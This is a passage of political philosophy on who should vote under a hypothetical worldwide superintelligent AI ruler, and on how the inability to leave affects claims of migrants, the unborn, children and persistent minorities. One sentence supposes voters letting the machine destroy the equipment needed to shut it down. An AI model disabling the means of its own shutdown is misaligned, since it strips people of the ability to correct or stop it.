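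## Who must be counted when nobody can leave

The freedom to leave can protect people from a bad government. To test whether it also affects who should vote, we can compare two rulers that differ only in whether people can leave.

### The same rules, with and without an exit

Suppose that in each of two worlds an AI enforces the same rules on the same eight billion people, and none of the rules concern leaving. In the open world, an independent settlement on Mars accepts anyone who asks, the journey is free, and life there is about as good as on Earth. In the closed world, Mars is empty.

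Now suppose that both AIs leave Rosa, a bus driver in Lima, off the electoral roll. One argument gives her the same claim to a vote in both worlds:

1. Anyone subject to a power's rules has a claim to a say in making them.
2. Whether Rosa is subject to the rules depends on how the ruler stands towards her where she lives, and not on whether she could live elsewhere.
3. Both rulers stand towards her in the same way.
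4. So she has a claim to a say in both worlds.

The history of suffrage supports this argument. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, half a century before women could vote throughout the United States. A woman in Massachusetts could have moved to Wyoming without learning a new language or crossing a national border, but hardly anyone now thinks that option made it fair for Massachusetts to deny her a vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) finds the all-subjected principle in the French Revolution, when Olympe de Gouges argued that if women had a right to mount the scaffold, they should also have a right to enter the legislature. Her argument didn't depend on whether women could leave France.

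The chance to leave isn't enough because, as Dahl argues in *On Democracy* (1998), even well-meaning governments neglect the interests of people who have no vote. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1861 whether Parliament ever looked at any question "with the eyes of a workingman". British workers could emigrate to America at the time, and a great many did, but those who stayed still had nobody to speak for them in Parliament.

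A second argument makes exit relevant to who should vote:

1. Anyone subject to a power's rules has a claim to a say in making them, unless there is a good reason to leave her out.
2. For some people, the fact that they can easily leave is such a reason, or part of one.
3. Nobody can leave the closed world.
4. So the ruler of the closed world may have to include some people whom the ruler of the open world may leave out.

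In *Democratic inclusion* (2018), the political theorist Rainer Bauböck sets out a theory of membership and seven critics respond. One of them, Honohan, supports the second premise, writing that the "possibility of voluntary exit reduces the risk of domination". Tourists therefore need legal protection but not a vote. The longer people stay, the harder it may be for them to leave, so long-term residents generally need a vote as well.

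Both arguments can include Rosa. She has spent her whole life in Lima, and a free flight to Mars doesn't seem a good enough reason to leave her out. The arguments differ on people like Tom, who lives on Mars and is on Earth for a two-week holiday. While he is here, the rules bind him as much as they bind Rosa, but few people would give him a vote. Suppose the settlement on Mars then fails and he can't go home. He hasn't moved and the rules haven't changed, but he will now spend the rest of his life under them, so it would be hard to keep excluding him as a visitor.

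This seems to favour the second argument, but Tom lost his exit at the same time as his stay became permanent. In real cases, one can happen without the other. In February 2020, Japan quarantined the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* at Yokohama with about 3,700 people aboard, and for two weeks the passengers couldn't leave. They had strong claims to medical care and a way to complain, but it would be odd to say they should have had a vote in Japanese elections. A Dane who has lived in Stockholm for thirty years could go home at any time, yet she has a much better claim to a vote in Sweden than the passengers had in Japan.

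Whether a person should have a vote seems to depend more on how long she is subjected than on whether she can leave. Losing the exit makes exclusion worse for someone who would have stayed anyway, because she can no longer escape the consequences. But losing the exit determines whether a person should have a vote mainly when it turns a short stay into a long one.

### Visitors, migrants and emigrants

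Ordinary democracies exclude several groups of people, or argue about whether to include them. Their reasons often depend on the assumption that a person has another country to live in. Under a superintelligent ruler, such reasons can still apply to the rules of a town or region, because people can move to another one, but they no longer apply to worldwide rules.

| Group | Usual reason for denying them a vote | Does it apply to worldwide rules? | Does it apply to local rules? |
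| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tourists | They are passing through | No | Yes |
| Temporary workers | They accepted the terms and will go home | No | For short stays |
| Resident foreigners | They belong to another state | No | Perhaps, while they settle in |
| Emigrants | They live elsewhere | No | Yes, once they have settled elsewhere |
| Would-be migrants | They have not arrived | No | People disagree, as they do now |

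Dahl gives the standard exception for tourists when he holds that a democracy "must include all persons subject to the laws of that state except transients" and people proved incapable of caring for themselves. Yet transients are subject to the laws too. Andrić regards them as a problem for every theory of who should vote, not just the all-subjected principle. If democracy means that people govern themselves, the fact that a state governs its tourists is some reason to let them vote, even if other reasons outweigh it.

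There are other reasons to exclude tourists from a vote. A tourist will be gone before most new laws take effect, knows little about local politics, can vote at home, and perhaps tacitly consented to the laws by coming. None of this applies to a Norwegian on holiday in Peru when the vote concerns a worldwide rule, because she will live under that rule both in Peru and back in Norway. Dahl's exception would remain in the constitution but would cover nobody in such a vote. It would still make sense for Peru's local elections, because she will soon leave Peru.

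Temporary workers are a harder case, even in ordinary states. In Bauböck's volume, Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson trace the current debate about inclusion to the Turkish guest workers who settled in West Germany. The workers paid taxes and made their lives there, but they, and sometimes their German-born children, weren't eligible for citizenship. The philosopher Michael Walzer compared the workers to metics, the resident foreigners of ancient Athens. Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that the injustice was to treat members of German society as visitors. Giving every visitor a vote wouldn't have fixed this, because the workers would still have counted as outsiders.

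A ruler with no outside can't make this mistake in quite the same way. A builder from Bangladesh might have a two-year contract in Dubai, but when it ends he will still be under the same worldwide rules, whether he stays or goes home. He also has no other government whose elections could make up for his exclusion from this one. And although he agreed to the terms of the job, he never agreed to be governed by this ruler.

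If everyone subject to a state belongs in its electorate, it seems that states should make long-term foreign residents citizens even if they don't want to be. Bauböck objects that immigrants have a right to choose between the citizenships open to them, and that states have obligations to each other about whom they claim as citizens. Honohan accepts mandatory citizenship because she thinks that people who depend on one another under the same government can't govern themselves properly if many of them have no political voice.

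Bauböck's objection would no longer hold under a ruler that governed everywhere, since there would be no other citizenship to choose and no other state to offend. Everyone could go on the electoral roll automatically. People wouldn't have to apply for the right to vote, but they could still refuse to use it, as someone who thought the ruler illegitimate might well do.

Miller gives a different reason for making newcomers wait to vote. He thinks a residence requirement, like a minimum voting age, is a rough test of whether someone knows enough about a country's politics to vote responsibly. This reason doesn't depend on people being able to leave, so it might still apply. But on the day the ruler took power, everyone on Earth would be a newcomer to its politics. Applying the requirement to everyone would leave nobody to vote, and applying it only to some would need a further reason. After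 that day, the only further newcomers would be children.

States disagree most about emigrants. López-Guerra (2005) argues in *Should Expatriates Vote?* that letting expatriates vote is essentially incompatible with democratic ideals. Rubio-Marín, in the *New York University Law Review*, thinks emigrants have a right to keep their original nationality, and with it the option of returning, but no similar right to vote from abroad. David Owen, as Bauböck reports, argues that citizens abroad should at least be able to vote in constitutional referendums, because they remain subject to the laws about their own status and to the general constitutional order.

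All three positions give everyone on Earth a vote on worldwide rules. If people lose their vote when they stop living under a government's laws, nobody under the ruler could lose theirs, because moving from Lima to Oslo would change only the local laws. If being subject to the constitutional order is enough for a vote on the constitution, everyone on Earth has that vote.

Exiles show that an exit can also be bad for democracy. Bauböck thinks that a newly democratic state should protect the rights of people whom a previous regime drove abroad, which can include voting rights. Miller replies that they can come home and vote, and that if they choose to stay away, the laws of their new country are the ones that shape their lives. But suppose the ruler in the open world sent its critics to Mars and refused to let them back. It could then deny them a vote on the ground that they no longer lived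 on Earth. The ruler of the closed world might imprison its critics, but it couldn't claim that they were no longer its subjects.

Abizadeh and Miller disagree about would-be migrants. Bloks (2024), in *Democratic Boundary Problems*, observes that this disagreement matters for policy as well as theory, since a state whose would-be immigrants could vote on its immigration laws would probably not build walls and fences. But if the ruler's territory had no outside, there would be no would-be migrants, and the disagreement would not arise.

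The dispute could return inside the ruler's territory, though. If Oslo may decide who moves there, and the machine turns away a nurse from Lagos, she has the same complaint about Oslo that a would-be migrant has about Norway today. But unlike a Nigerian whom Norway refuses today, she also has a vote on the worldwide rules, including the one that lets cities turn people away.

In all these cases, the closed world removes an excuse for denying someone a vote. The ruler can't tell the builder that he will soon be going home, or the woman in Oslo that she has moved away. But the reason to give them a vote is that they live under the rules, and that reason would also have applied in the open world if they had lived there permanently. Someone who doesn't believe that subjection gives anyone a claim to a vote can accept that all the excuses are gone and still see no reason to hold an election. The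 second argument wouldn't persuade such a person either, since it also starts from subjection.

Bauböck's own theory might supply a new reason. He gives citizenship to people who have a stake in membership, meaning that their autonomy and well-being are linked to how a particular community governs itself and flourishes. Miller objects that this might exclude the very rich, who can change countries easily and so may not care what happens to any of them. A billionaire couldn't move beyond the ruler's reach, so she would gain the stake she had lacked. But this is a strange argument for giving her a vote, because hardly anyone thinks rich people should lose theirs now. Bauböck would probably object to the ruler on other grounds, since he thinks democracy is impossible without boundaries between political communities.

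### People not yet born

Someone who will be born in 2150 isn't subject to anything today, because she doesn't exist. But in the closed world, if the ruler and its rules last until then, she will almost certainly live under them from birth, even though nobody can say now who she will be. In the open world, she might be born on Mars, outside the ruler's reach. Swedish law is also less certain to apply to future people, because a Swede's great-grandchildren may grow up in Canada.

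This seems to be a reason for giving people not yet born some kind of say now, especially in rules without time limits. Ordinary democracies tend to neglect them. Blog of the APA (2025) describes a built-in bias towards the short term, because people who aren't born can't vote and governments prefer policies that bring benefits soon. Many writers have proposed institutions to correct this, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has appointed a commissioner for intergenerational fairness. A worldwide ruler might have a similar official, or a group of representatives who voted for people not yet born.

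Lagerspetz doubts that this would give future people a say. In his view, representation counts as participation only if the people represented can authorise their representatives, which the unborn can't do. He thinks appointing someone to speak for them might lead to better decisions, but that they have no right to it. Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, similarly denies that anyone can politically represent future persons, but accepts that decision-makers can consider their interests.

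By contrast, Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, thinks that a claim to represent people can sometimes be democratically legitimate even if they haven't authorised it. He objects instead that future people aren't subject to present decisions. The philosopher Axel Gosseries had argued that today's decisions govern them. Beckman answers that governing people depends on de facto authority, and that imposing burdens on them is neither necessary nor sufficient. He thinks such authority is unlikely ever to exist between generations.

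A government that buries nuclear waste under a hillside may endanger people who live there in 2150, but it doesn't give them orders. A tax law passed today does give orders, and it might still be in force in 2150. Even then, Beckman could say that the people of 2150 are governed by their own institutions, which recognise the old law and could repeal it.

That is convincing for Sweden, but less so for a ruler whose founders made a rule that nobody could ever change. In 2150 no living person would be keeping the rule in force, because the machine would be carrying out the founders' instruction. If people still generally accepted the founders' right to decide, the founders would have something very close to the authority that Beckman thinks unlikely. If people rejected that right and the machine enforced the rule anyway, they would still be subject to coercion on Abizadeh's account, because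 the founders had authorised force against them. Someone who buries a landmine today can injure a child born in twenty years' time, and founders can likewise coerce people born a century later by ordering a machine to use force against them.

Another reason for leaving out the unborn applies to the all-affected principle but not to the all-subjected principle. Tännsjö claims in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. Someone might think this because large decisions change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Suppose the ruler moves millions of people to new cities, and a girl is born in 2150 whose great-grandparents met only because of the move. She can't complain that the move left her worse off, because without it she wouldn't have existed. But if the ruler stops her boat at the harbour gate, she is subject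 to its rules, however she came to be born.

### Whether later generations can change the rules

Much therefore depends on whether people born later can revise the rules. If they can, a rule they choose to keep is partly their own. They are owed a vote when they are old enough, and they don't need a representative a century in advance. If they can't, the founders rule them for life. People in the open world who hated a permanent rule could at least go to Mars. In the closed world, changing the rules is the only way to escape them, so founders who know that nobody will be able to leave have a stronger duty to keep the rules open to change. This is the clearest case in which the loss of exit adds to what a ruler owes people, though it affects what they can vote on rather than who gets a vote.

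Good intentions don't remove this duty. *Power and future people's freedom*, in the *Journal of Political Power*, argues that constitutional provisions can dominate later generations under certain conditions, even when they are meant to protect those generations from climate change. It argues that greenhouse gas emissions don't dominate them, because being hurt by climate change isn't the same as being subject to earlier people's capacity to interfere. So a permanent worldwide ban on burning coal might give people in 2150 a better climate but less control over their own laws. They might be glad of the ban, but they couldn't repeal it even if, say, a volcanic winter made a warmer planet desirable.

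A representative for the unborn couldn't fully solve this problem. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023), Beckman distinguishes including people in decisions from giving them power over the constitution. Proxies might include future people in decisions, but the unborn can't create or amend a constitution. He therefore concludes that full democratic legitimacy between generations is impossible, and that justice should guide how we treat future people instead. At today's birth rate, about 130 billion people will be born in the next thousand years, so a representative who cast one vote for each of them would outvote the living in every election.

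Some theorists want to limit how far later generations may revise what they inherit. In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) disagrees with one of them, the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara. On Ferrara's "sequential" view, the people who own a constitution include past and future generations, so the living may amend it only within limits, and a constitutional court must represent "the entire multi-generational people" (quoted in Gosseries). Gosseries defends the rival "serial" view, on which each living generation in turn is sovereign.

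In ordinary states, these views differ less than they seem to. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But the clause lasts only as long as Germans are willing to honour it, since judges, soldiers and officials have to enforce it. A superintelligent ruler might enforce a clause forever, whatever people alive at the time thought of it. Under Ferrara's view, the founders would then have far more power than the drafters of any existing constitution.

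Gosseries's view seems safer under such a ruler, but it needs one limit. If each generation could do anything it liked, one could vote to make all its rules permanent and would then be the last generation with any real power. A rule against this would restrict every generation a little to keep later ones free. Some ordinary decisions can have the same effect. If voters let the machine destroy the equipment people would need to shut it down, a later majority could repeal the decision, but that would not bring the equipment back.

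### Children

Children differ from all these groups because nobody excludes them on the ground that they could leave. A five-year-old can't emigrate alone from either Sweden or the closed world. Dahl excludes children because they can't yet judge their own interests well enough, so parents have to protect those interests for them, and the government may have to step in if parents fail. This reason is equally strong or weak under both rulers.

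Beckman points out that calling children excluded already treats them as members of the relevant group. Nobody describes Swedish children as excluded from elections in Japan. Bauböck accounts for this by distinguishing the citizenry, which includes children, from the demos, the people who can vote. Kymlicka and Donaldson think the distinction hides a contradiction. Children, who make up about a third of the population, qualify as citizens if the test is belonging to a society. But if the test is being able to argue about political proposals, it rules out young children and some adults with cognitive disabilities. Kymlicka and Donaldson would drop the second test and also include domesticated animals. Honohan takes a middle position on children and people with cognitive disabilities. She would give them opportunities to participate in proportion to their abilities, which she thinks people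 have seriously underestimated.

A test of ability could be dangerous under a superintelligent ruler, because all adults might seem like children compared with the machine. Dahl rejects rule by experts partly because no adults are so much better qualified than others that they should have complete authority. A superintelligence might be that much better qualified. But Dahl also argues that rulers need more than knowledge. They must be reliably devoted to the public good, and he expects unchecked rulers to become despots within a few generations. And when voters set the machine's rules, the relevant comparison is between voters and people who can't vote. The machine's intelligence doesn't make a voter in Oslo any better qualified than Rosa to decide how people in Lima should live.

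Most children also gain the vote when they grow up, which makes their exclusion easier to justify than that of a wowho will never have a vote. But this is true only if there is something left to decide. A boy who turns 18 the day after the founders make their rules permanent will be able to vote for the rest of his life without being able to change any of those rules.

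## How much say people need when losers cannot leave

Even when the rules are open to change, a vote gives people no influence if they lose every worldwide election. Under a superintelligent ruler, they also can't move to a place where their side might win.

Abizadeh requires both participation and terms consistent with people's freedom and equality. A worldwide election in which every adult has one vote meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because he thinks people should be able to see their laws as the outcome of their own free and reasoned discussion as equals. A minority cannot see the laws that way if a permanent majority decides without giving reasons.

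Suppose the majority listens for a year, replies to every objection and then votes exactly as before. In his 2008 article, Abizadeh deliberately leaves open what political equality requires, so he doesn't settle whether the minority still has a complaint. It seems to have one. A superintelligent machine could write the majority's replies, so the majority could fulfil a duty to give reasons with very little effort.

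### More say for people with more at stake

Treating people as equals might not mean giving them equal votes. Some people object to Abizadeh's argument about borders on the ground that citizens have more at stake in their own border than foreigners do. Abizadeh answers that this is false of the Africans who risk their lives crossing the sea between Morocco and Spain, but he agrees that stakes matter. He suggests a scale:

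- the weakest rights of participation for foreigners to whom entry is worth little
- a greater say for foreigners to whom entry is a valuable option
- a still greater say for foreigners who need to enter to have an adequate range of options
- perhaps the greatest say for citizens

A person must be subject to coercion, not just have something at stake, to be on this scale. If she is, her stakes help determine how much say she gets.

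Under a superintelligent ruler there are no foreigners, so everyone would be in the top group. But the ruler's rules would still close options that matter more to some people than to others. For example, a ban on fishing the high seas would take away a skipper's livelihood but no option that a dentist wants. If people vote on one rule at a time, the scale would still give the skipper more say than the dentist. If they vote on the ruler's whole code, much of this difference may disappear, because other rules will matter more to the dentist.

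Robert Goodin, in Bowman's collection, uses this evening-out of stakes to defend one person, one vote. Elected representatives decide many matters, and if people's stakes are roughly equal across all of them, equal votes are fair enough. The argument doesn't work for a body with a single task, such as a water board, so it supports equal votes better under a comprehensive ruler than under a minimal one that only bans weapons. Everyone has a stake in not dying in an epidemic, but microbiologists could also lose their work, and a minimal ruler makes no other rules that would even this out.

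Someone would have to measure the stakes. Goodin describes a scheme that gives everyone the same number of points each year to divide among votes as they like, so the skipper could spend most of hers on fishing. He warns that if people could get extra points by reporting high stakes, they would exaggerate. A superintelligence might estimate stakes without asking, but then the machine would decide how much each vote counts. Abizadeh insists that nobody can legitimately decide which options are valuable to whom unless the people concerned take part.

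Unequal votes also have a bad history. British landowners with estates in two constituencies could once vote in both, and Goodin notes that more than 6 per cent of registered voters in 1911 had more than one vote. The landowners could truthfully have said that they had something at stake in each place.

A simpler way to give some people more influence is to let a smaller group decide. *A(nother) democratic case for federalism* (Da Silva, 2024) gives the example of a bridge over the road from a city to a beach. If the bridge is too low for buses, city residents without cars can't get to the beach, while rural drivers may not notice the problem. Letting the city decide gives each resident a larger share of the decision without counting anyone's ballot twice. This suits people who live near each other but wouldn't help skippers scattered along the world's coasts.

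### A group that always loses

Neither equal nor graded votes ensure that everyone sometimes wins. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), Abizadeh argues that strict majority rule can conflict with political equality because of persistent minorities. Da Silva quotes his definition of a persistent minority as a group whose preferences are "negatively correlated with those of a persistent majority" on many issues over a long time. French Canadians would be one if Canada decided everything by national majority vote.

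An invented example shows how much it matters whether people who always lose can leave. Suppose 30 per cent of the world's people, or 2.4 billion, lose every vote. The resulting rules cost each of them $1,000 a year, in money or in things they would pay that much to keep, and each expects to live another fifty years. In one version, each can move to an independent settlement for a one-off cost of $12,000, which includes everything they would lose by moving. In the other, nobody can leave.

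| Yearly cost of losing | Fifty-year loss if leaving costs $12,000 | Fifty-year loss if nobody can leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | $10,000, because staying is cheaper | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | $12,000 | $50,000 |
| $3,000 | $12,000 | $150,000 |

A person who can leave at once never loses more than $12,000, however badly the majority treats the people who stay. Without that option, her loss grows with every new rule against her. Being able to leave protects only people who can afford it, and even they may lose up to $12,000, so it doesn't make the majority's conduct fair.

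Suppose instead that a different 30 per cent of people lost each vote. Each person would then lose $300 a year on average, or $15,000 over fifty years. The total loss would be the same, but nobody would be likely to lose close to $50,000. Miller prefers political units whose members have overlapping interests, and such units would help to spread losses in this way.

Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake would help the minority in some cases. For every hundred people, the thirty losers each lose $1,000 a year, or $30,000 in total. If the other seventy gain $100 each, their gains total $7,000, and the weighted vote would defeat the rule. But if they gain $500 each, their gains total $35,000, and the minority loses again even though each of its members has twice as much at stake as each member of the majority.

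Miller observes that redrawing boundaries has sometimes made democracy work better by letting populations that couldn't live together as one people form separate countries or units within a federation. Separate countries are impossible under a superintelligent ruler. Solidarity might make the majority more considerate, as Miller hopes, but people who lose every vote and can't leave would be unwise to rely on it.

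### Bad luck or too little power?

Abizadeh argues that a person has more power when many others are disposed to act with her, even if she has no influence over them. He calls this the power of numbers. On this view, people who keep losing may have less power than others, rather than just worse luck, even if every vote counts equally.

In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) test this idea on an imaginary electorate that repeatedly votes on white supremacy. All 2,000,001 white voters always support it and all 1,000,000 black voters always oppose it. Each black voter plainly has an objection, but Ingham and Kolodny doubt that her objection can be that she has less power than an individual white voter. If one white voter switched sides, white supremacy would still win, so he can't change the result either.

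The power-of-numbers view is right only if the white voter would be on the winning side whichever way he voted. That might be true if whatever changed his mind would also have changed other white voters' minds. Ingham and Kolodny reply with the example of a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather. To judge someone's power, we should ask what would happen if he acted differently given the same past. They add that if Abizadeh's method worked, it would also require extra power for libertarians or Bolsheviks who are always outnumbered, which Abizadeh wants to avoid.

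The rain example is a serious problem for Abizadeh's account. Abizadeh (2025) has since argued that someone can play a causal role in an outcome without making a difference to it. This may help explain how each member of a large majority shares in what the majority does, but it doesn't show that the white voter could have got a different result.

The minority's complaint doesn't depend on this dispute. Ingham and Kolodny mention other possible grounds for it: black voters never get what they want, the policies oppress them, and white voters as a group always decide. These call for different remedies. Rights that no vote can override may be enough if the problem is the policies, but if the problem is that one group decides everything, the other group needs to make some decisions itself.

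The reply that losers are only unlucky is also weaker under a superintelligent ruler because, unlike a gambler in a casino, people who keep losing cannot leave.

Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, thinks that frequent referendums can, under certain conditions, keep the same people from always losing. People belong to many groups at once. A woman who belongs to a religious minority may also be a tenant, a cyclist and a parent, and she will be in the majority on some of the questions that concern her. These changing majorities have less chance to form if people only elect representatives every few years. A superintelligent ruler could easily hold a referendum every week. But a victory on cycle lanes doesn't make up for a defeat on freedom of worship. The persistent losers in the example could win half of all votes and still lose $1,000 a year if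 they lost the important ones.

### How large a majority should a new rule need?

Another remedy is to require more than a bare majority. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on. The larger the required majority, the less harm she can expect from decisions that others make against her wishes, and she can expect none if everyone must agree. But a larger majority also takes more time and effort to assemble. This effort rises very steeply near unanimity, because each remaining opponent can demand large concessions for agreeing. The best rule minimises the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement, and it need not be a simple majority.

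The earlier example shows why exit matters to this calculation. Suppose the person doesn't know how large the opposing groups will be. Ending up in a group that always loses costs her $12,000 if she can leave and $50,000 if she can't. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Votes needed for a new rule | Chance that she always loses | Cost of reaching agreement | Total expected cost if leaving costs $12,000 | Total expected cost if nobody can leave |
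| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | 30% | $1,000 | $4,600 | $16,000 |
| Two-thirds | 20% | $4,000 | $6,400 | $14,000 |
| Four-fifths | 5% | $8,000 | $8,600 | $10,500 |
| All | 0% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Under simple majority rule without an exit, for example, she has a 30 per cent chance of losing $50,000, an expected loss of $15,000, and pays another $1,000 for reaching agreement. Simple majority rule costs her the least when she can leave, but requiring a four-fifths majority costs her the least when she cannot. Different figures could give different answers, but in general, the more people lose when they are outvoted, the more it is worth paying to avoid outvoting them.

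A superintelligence might also lower the cost of reaching agreement, since it could talk to eight billion people at once and look for compromises that nobody had noticed. If it cut that cost to a tenth, a four-fifths majority would still be the cheapest rule without an exit, at $3,300. Unanimity would cost $6,000, compared with $15,100 for simple majority rule. The estimate for unanimity may be too low, though, because better communication doesn't stop someone from refusing a good compromise in the hope of a bribe.

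The size of the group that a voting threshold is meant to protect also matters. A two-thirds requirement does not protect a minority of 30 per cent, because the other 70 per cent can still pass whatever they like. This minority can block a proposal only if passing it requires more than 70 per cent of the vote.

### Vetoes and the status quo

Buchanan and Tullock's calculation counts the harm that new rules do but leaves out the harm that continues when a good rule fails to pass. Klosko (2005), in *Democracy and Liberty*, reports the political scientist Ian Shapiro's objection that requiring unanimity for a constitution favours the status quo. Shapiro points out that governments aren't the only source of domination, so when a government doesn't act, many people remain at the mercy of someone else. For example, a rule that makes labour laws harder to pass does not help a factory worker whose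 employer mistreats him.

American history supports this objection. *When Should the Majority Rule?* notes that supermajority rules such as the filibuster in the US Senate protect minorities' interests, though arguably not their rights. For decades, southern senators used the filibuster to stop federal laws against lynching. They were a minority in the Senate, but the people who most needed protection were black southerners, most of whom couldn't vote.

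A veto for particular groups can have the same effect. In 2015 a narrow majority of the Northern Ireland Assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but unionist members blocked it with a procedure designed to protect unionists and nationalists from each other. Gay couples had no veto, and one wouldn't have helped them, because a veto can only protect people from harmful new rules and they wanted the law to change.

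Under a superintelligent ruler, the status quo would include everything the machine already enforces. If the founders wrote a thousand rules by simple majority and then required four-fifths to change any of them, just over a fifth of the voters could keep everyone else under those rules forever. People in ordinary states can sometimes ignore an outdated law that nobody manages to repeal, but they could not do so if a machine enforced every rule perfectly.

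One answer is to require four-fifths of voters to make a rule but only a bare majority to repeal it. This would suit the fishing ban, but it would also let a bare majority repeal a ban on slavery. Another is to make rules expire after, say, twenty years unless four-fifths of voters renew them, but a ban on slavery could then expire too. A constitution could make basic protections permanent, so that no majority could repeal them. The founders would then have to agree on which protections are basic, and they would be likely to overlook protections that other people need.

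The case for requiring large majorities is strongest for new restrictions that people can't escape and that voters could later remove. It is weak for laws that protect people from each other. A minority that needs such a law would be better off with a right that courts can enforce even if the minority loses every vote.

### Moving between communities

A persistent minority might also become a majority in a smaller area. Gerken argues in *A New Progressive Federalism* that minorities and dissenters can now rule locally in the United States, but acknowledges that Americans have invoked states' rights to defend slavery and racial segregation. According to Da Silva, Abizadeh thinks federalism is most likely to help a minority if it lives in one area, if only one social division separates it from the majority, and if nobody has informal power over other people's political preferences. Most of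 the world's minorities are scattered, and religion, language and wealth all divide them. But if people could move freely under a superintelligent ruler, those who agreed could gather in one place.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a world of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his opening thought experiment, anyone can imagine a world and its inhabitants into existence, but every inhabitant may leave and imagine another. A world lasts only if none of its members would rather live in some other lasting world. Nobody can exploit the others for long, because they would leave. Nozick thought the closest possible real-life version is a framework in which people form many communities and move between them. A community could be communist or strictly religious, but it couldn't force outsiders to join.

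Nozick knew that reality would fall short of the thought experiment. Communities affect their neighbours, moving is costly, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore accepted that the framework might need a central authority to settle disputes between communities and protect people's right to leave. A superintelligent ruler could do this very well, but nobody could leave the ruler's own authority.

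In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes several possible futures. In one, a benevolent AI dictator divides the Earth into sectors for people with different tastes, such as religious, artistic and hedonistic sectors, and anyone may move between them. Each sector has its own local rules, while universal rules forbid people to harm each other, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. Someone who breaks a local rule may choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. Two women who fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality can therefore choose banishment over prison, but they may never see their old friends again unless the friends move too.

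Tegmark's AI chooses the universal rules itself instead of letting voters choose them, but the example still shows how moving can and can't help people who lose worldwide votes.

| What a person objects to | Does moving to another community help? |
| --- | --- |
| Her community forbids her to marry a woman | Yes, if a more liberal one will admit her |
| Worldwide rules forbid everyone to own a gun | No |
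| Worldwide rules require every child to learn about other communities | No |
| The community she wants to join admits only people who share its religion | No, though she can try another |
| Worldwide rules allow each person to move only once in ten years | No |

In the earlier example, suppose that $700 of each loser's $1,000 annual loss comes from local rules and $300 from worldwide ones, and that moving to a friendlier community costs $5,000. Someone who moves loses $20,000 over fifty years instead of $50,000. Moving greatly reduces her loss but doesn't cap it, because the majority can always make the worldwide rules worse.

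The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further than Nozick in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). As Klosko describes it, he replaces the self-contained state with a collection of groups that form and dissolve as people move between them. Kukathas would tolerate communities that treat their members harshly as long as the members are free to leave. He also wants no single power to control the whole archipelago. A superintelligent ruler could set up similar communities, but because it would control them all, Kukathas's reason for trusting them would not apply.

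Susan Moller Okin (2002) objected in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" that girls in strict communities are often those who most need to leave and are least able to. They may have little education, marry young and know hardly anyone outside. In Tegmark's scenario, the AI partly solves this by teaching all children about the rest of humanity and their right to move. That seems a good rule, but some religious parents would hate it, and they couldn't escape it by moving. Making communities easier to leave therefore requires more worldwide rules that nobody can escape.

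Local self-government also lasts only as long as voters worldwide allow it. Da Silva defines federalism as giving each level of government final authority over at least one subject. He contrasts this with Scotland, whose powers the British Parliament could legally take back. Communities under the ruler would be in Scotland's position, even with a constitutional promise, unless the machine refused the majority's order to abolish them.

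### Who may enter a community?

Freedom to leave a community is of little use to someone no other community will admit. Abizadeh's argument about borders also applies to every border inside the ruler's territory, so outsiders have a claim to a say in each community's entry rules.

Abizadeh also shows why the usual defence of separate communities, that their variety gives everyone more ways to live, doesn't justify closing them. A religious village offers no option to a man it refuses to admit. If every community may close its border, many people can't choose from the variety that exists.

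Letting people choose their neighbours doesn't solve the problem either, because a right to exclude others can leave more people in company they don't want. Abizadeh imagines two states and five groups of equal size. Groups A and B want to live only with each other. D and E want the same, but C wants to join them. If D and E may keep C out, C has to live with A and B, and all three groups are unhappy. If D and E have to let C in, only D and E are unhappy.

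He makes an exception for entrenched minorities, who may need some control over entry in special conditions. Suppose 5,000 members of a small religion start a town under the superintelligent ruler, and 20,000 people who dislike the religion move in and vote to ban it. Completely open borders would have destroyed the one place where the religion's members could win votes. A town of millions would face much less danger from newcomers, so it would have a weaker case for closing its border.

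Someone still has to decide which communities qualify. Under the ruler, a worldwide electorate could at least make this decision, whereas Abizadeh was writing about a world without one. But if that electorate decides by simple majority, the religion's members could lose that vote too. Moving therefore can't replace protection in the worldwide vote, because that vote determines whether people can move.

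### A reserve or a way into space

Moving between communities is only internal exit. To offer true exit, the ruler could set aside a reserve, such as a large island, where it doesn't enforce its rules, and let anyone move there. A whole persistent minority might not fit. If 2.4 billion people moved to Greenland, it would be nearly as crowded as Bangladesh, and ice covers most of the island. But the reserve would also benefit people who stay, because they could move there if things got worse. The reserve would have a border too, and if the people living there began turning newcomers away, Abizadeh's argument would apply to them.

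Such a reserve would last only as long as the voters allowed it. Suppose a woman gives up her job and home to live on the island, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the voters will take it back. The chance that it lasts fifty years is about 8 per cent. Her $12,000 might therefore buy only a temporary escape, after which she would lose every vote again.

Suppose voters withdraw the machine's authorisation to use force on an island reserve, but could abolish the reserve by a single vote. Whether the islanders are still subject to the ruler depends on what subjection is. On Abizadeh's account, they are no longer subject to its coercion, even though the voters could restore the authorisation tomorrow. On a domination view, they remain at the voters' mercy. The domination view seems closer to the truth here, because the reserve could be abolished so easily. At the very least, the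 islanders should have a say in any vote to abolish it, since that vote could bring them back under the ruler's force.

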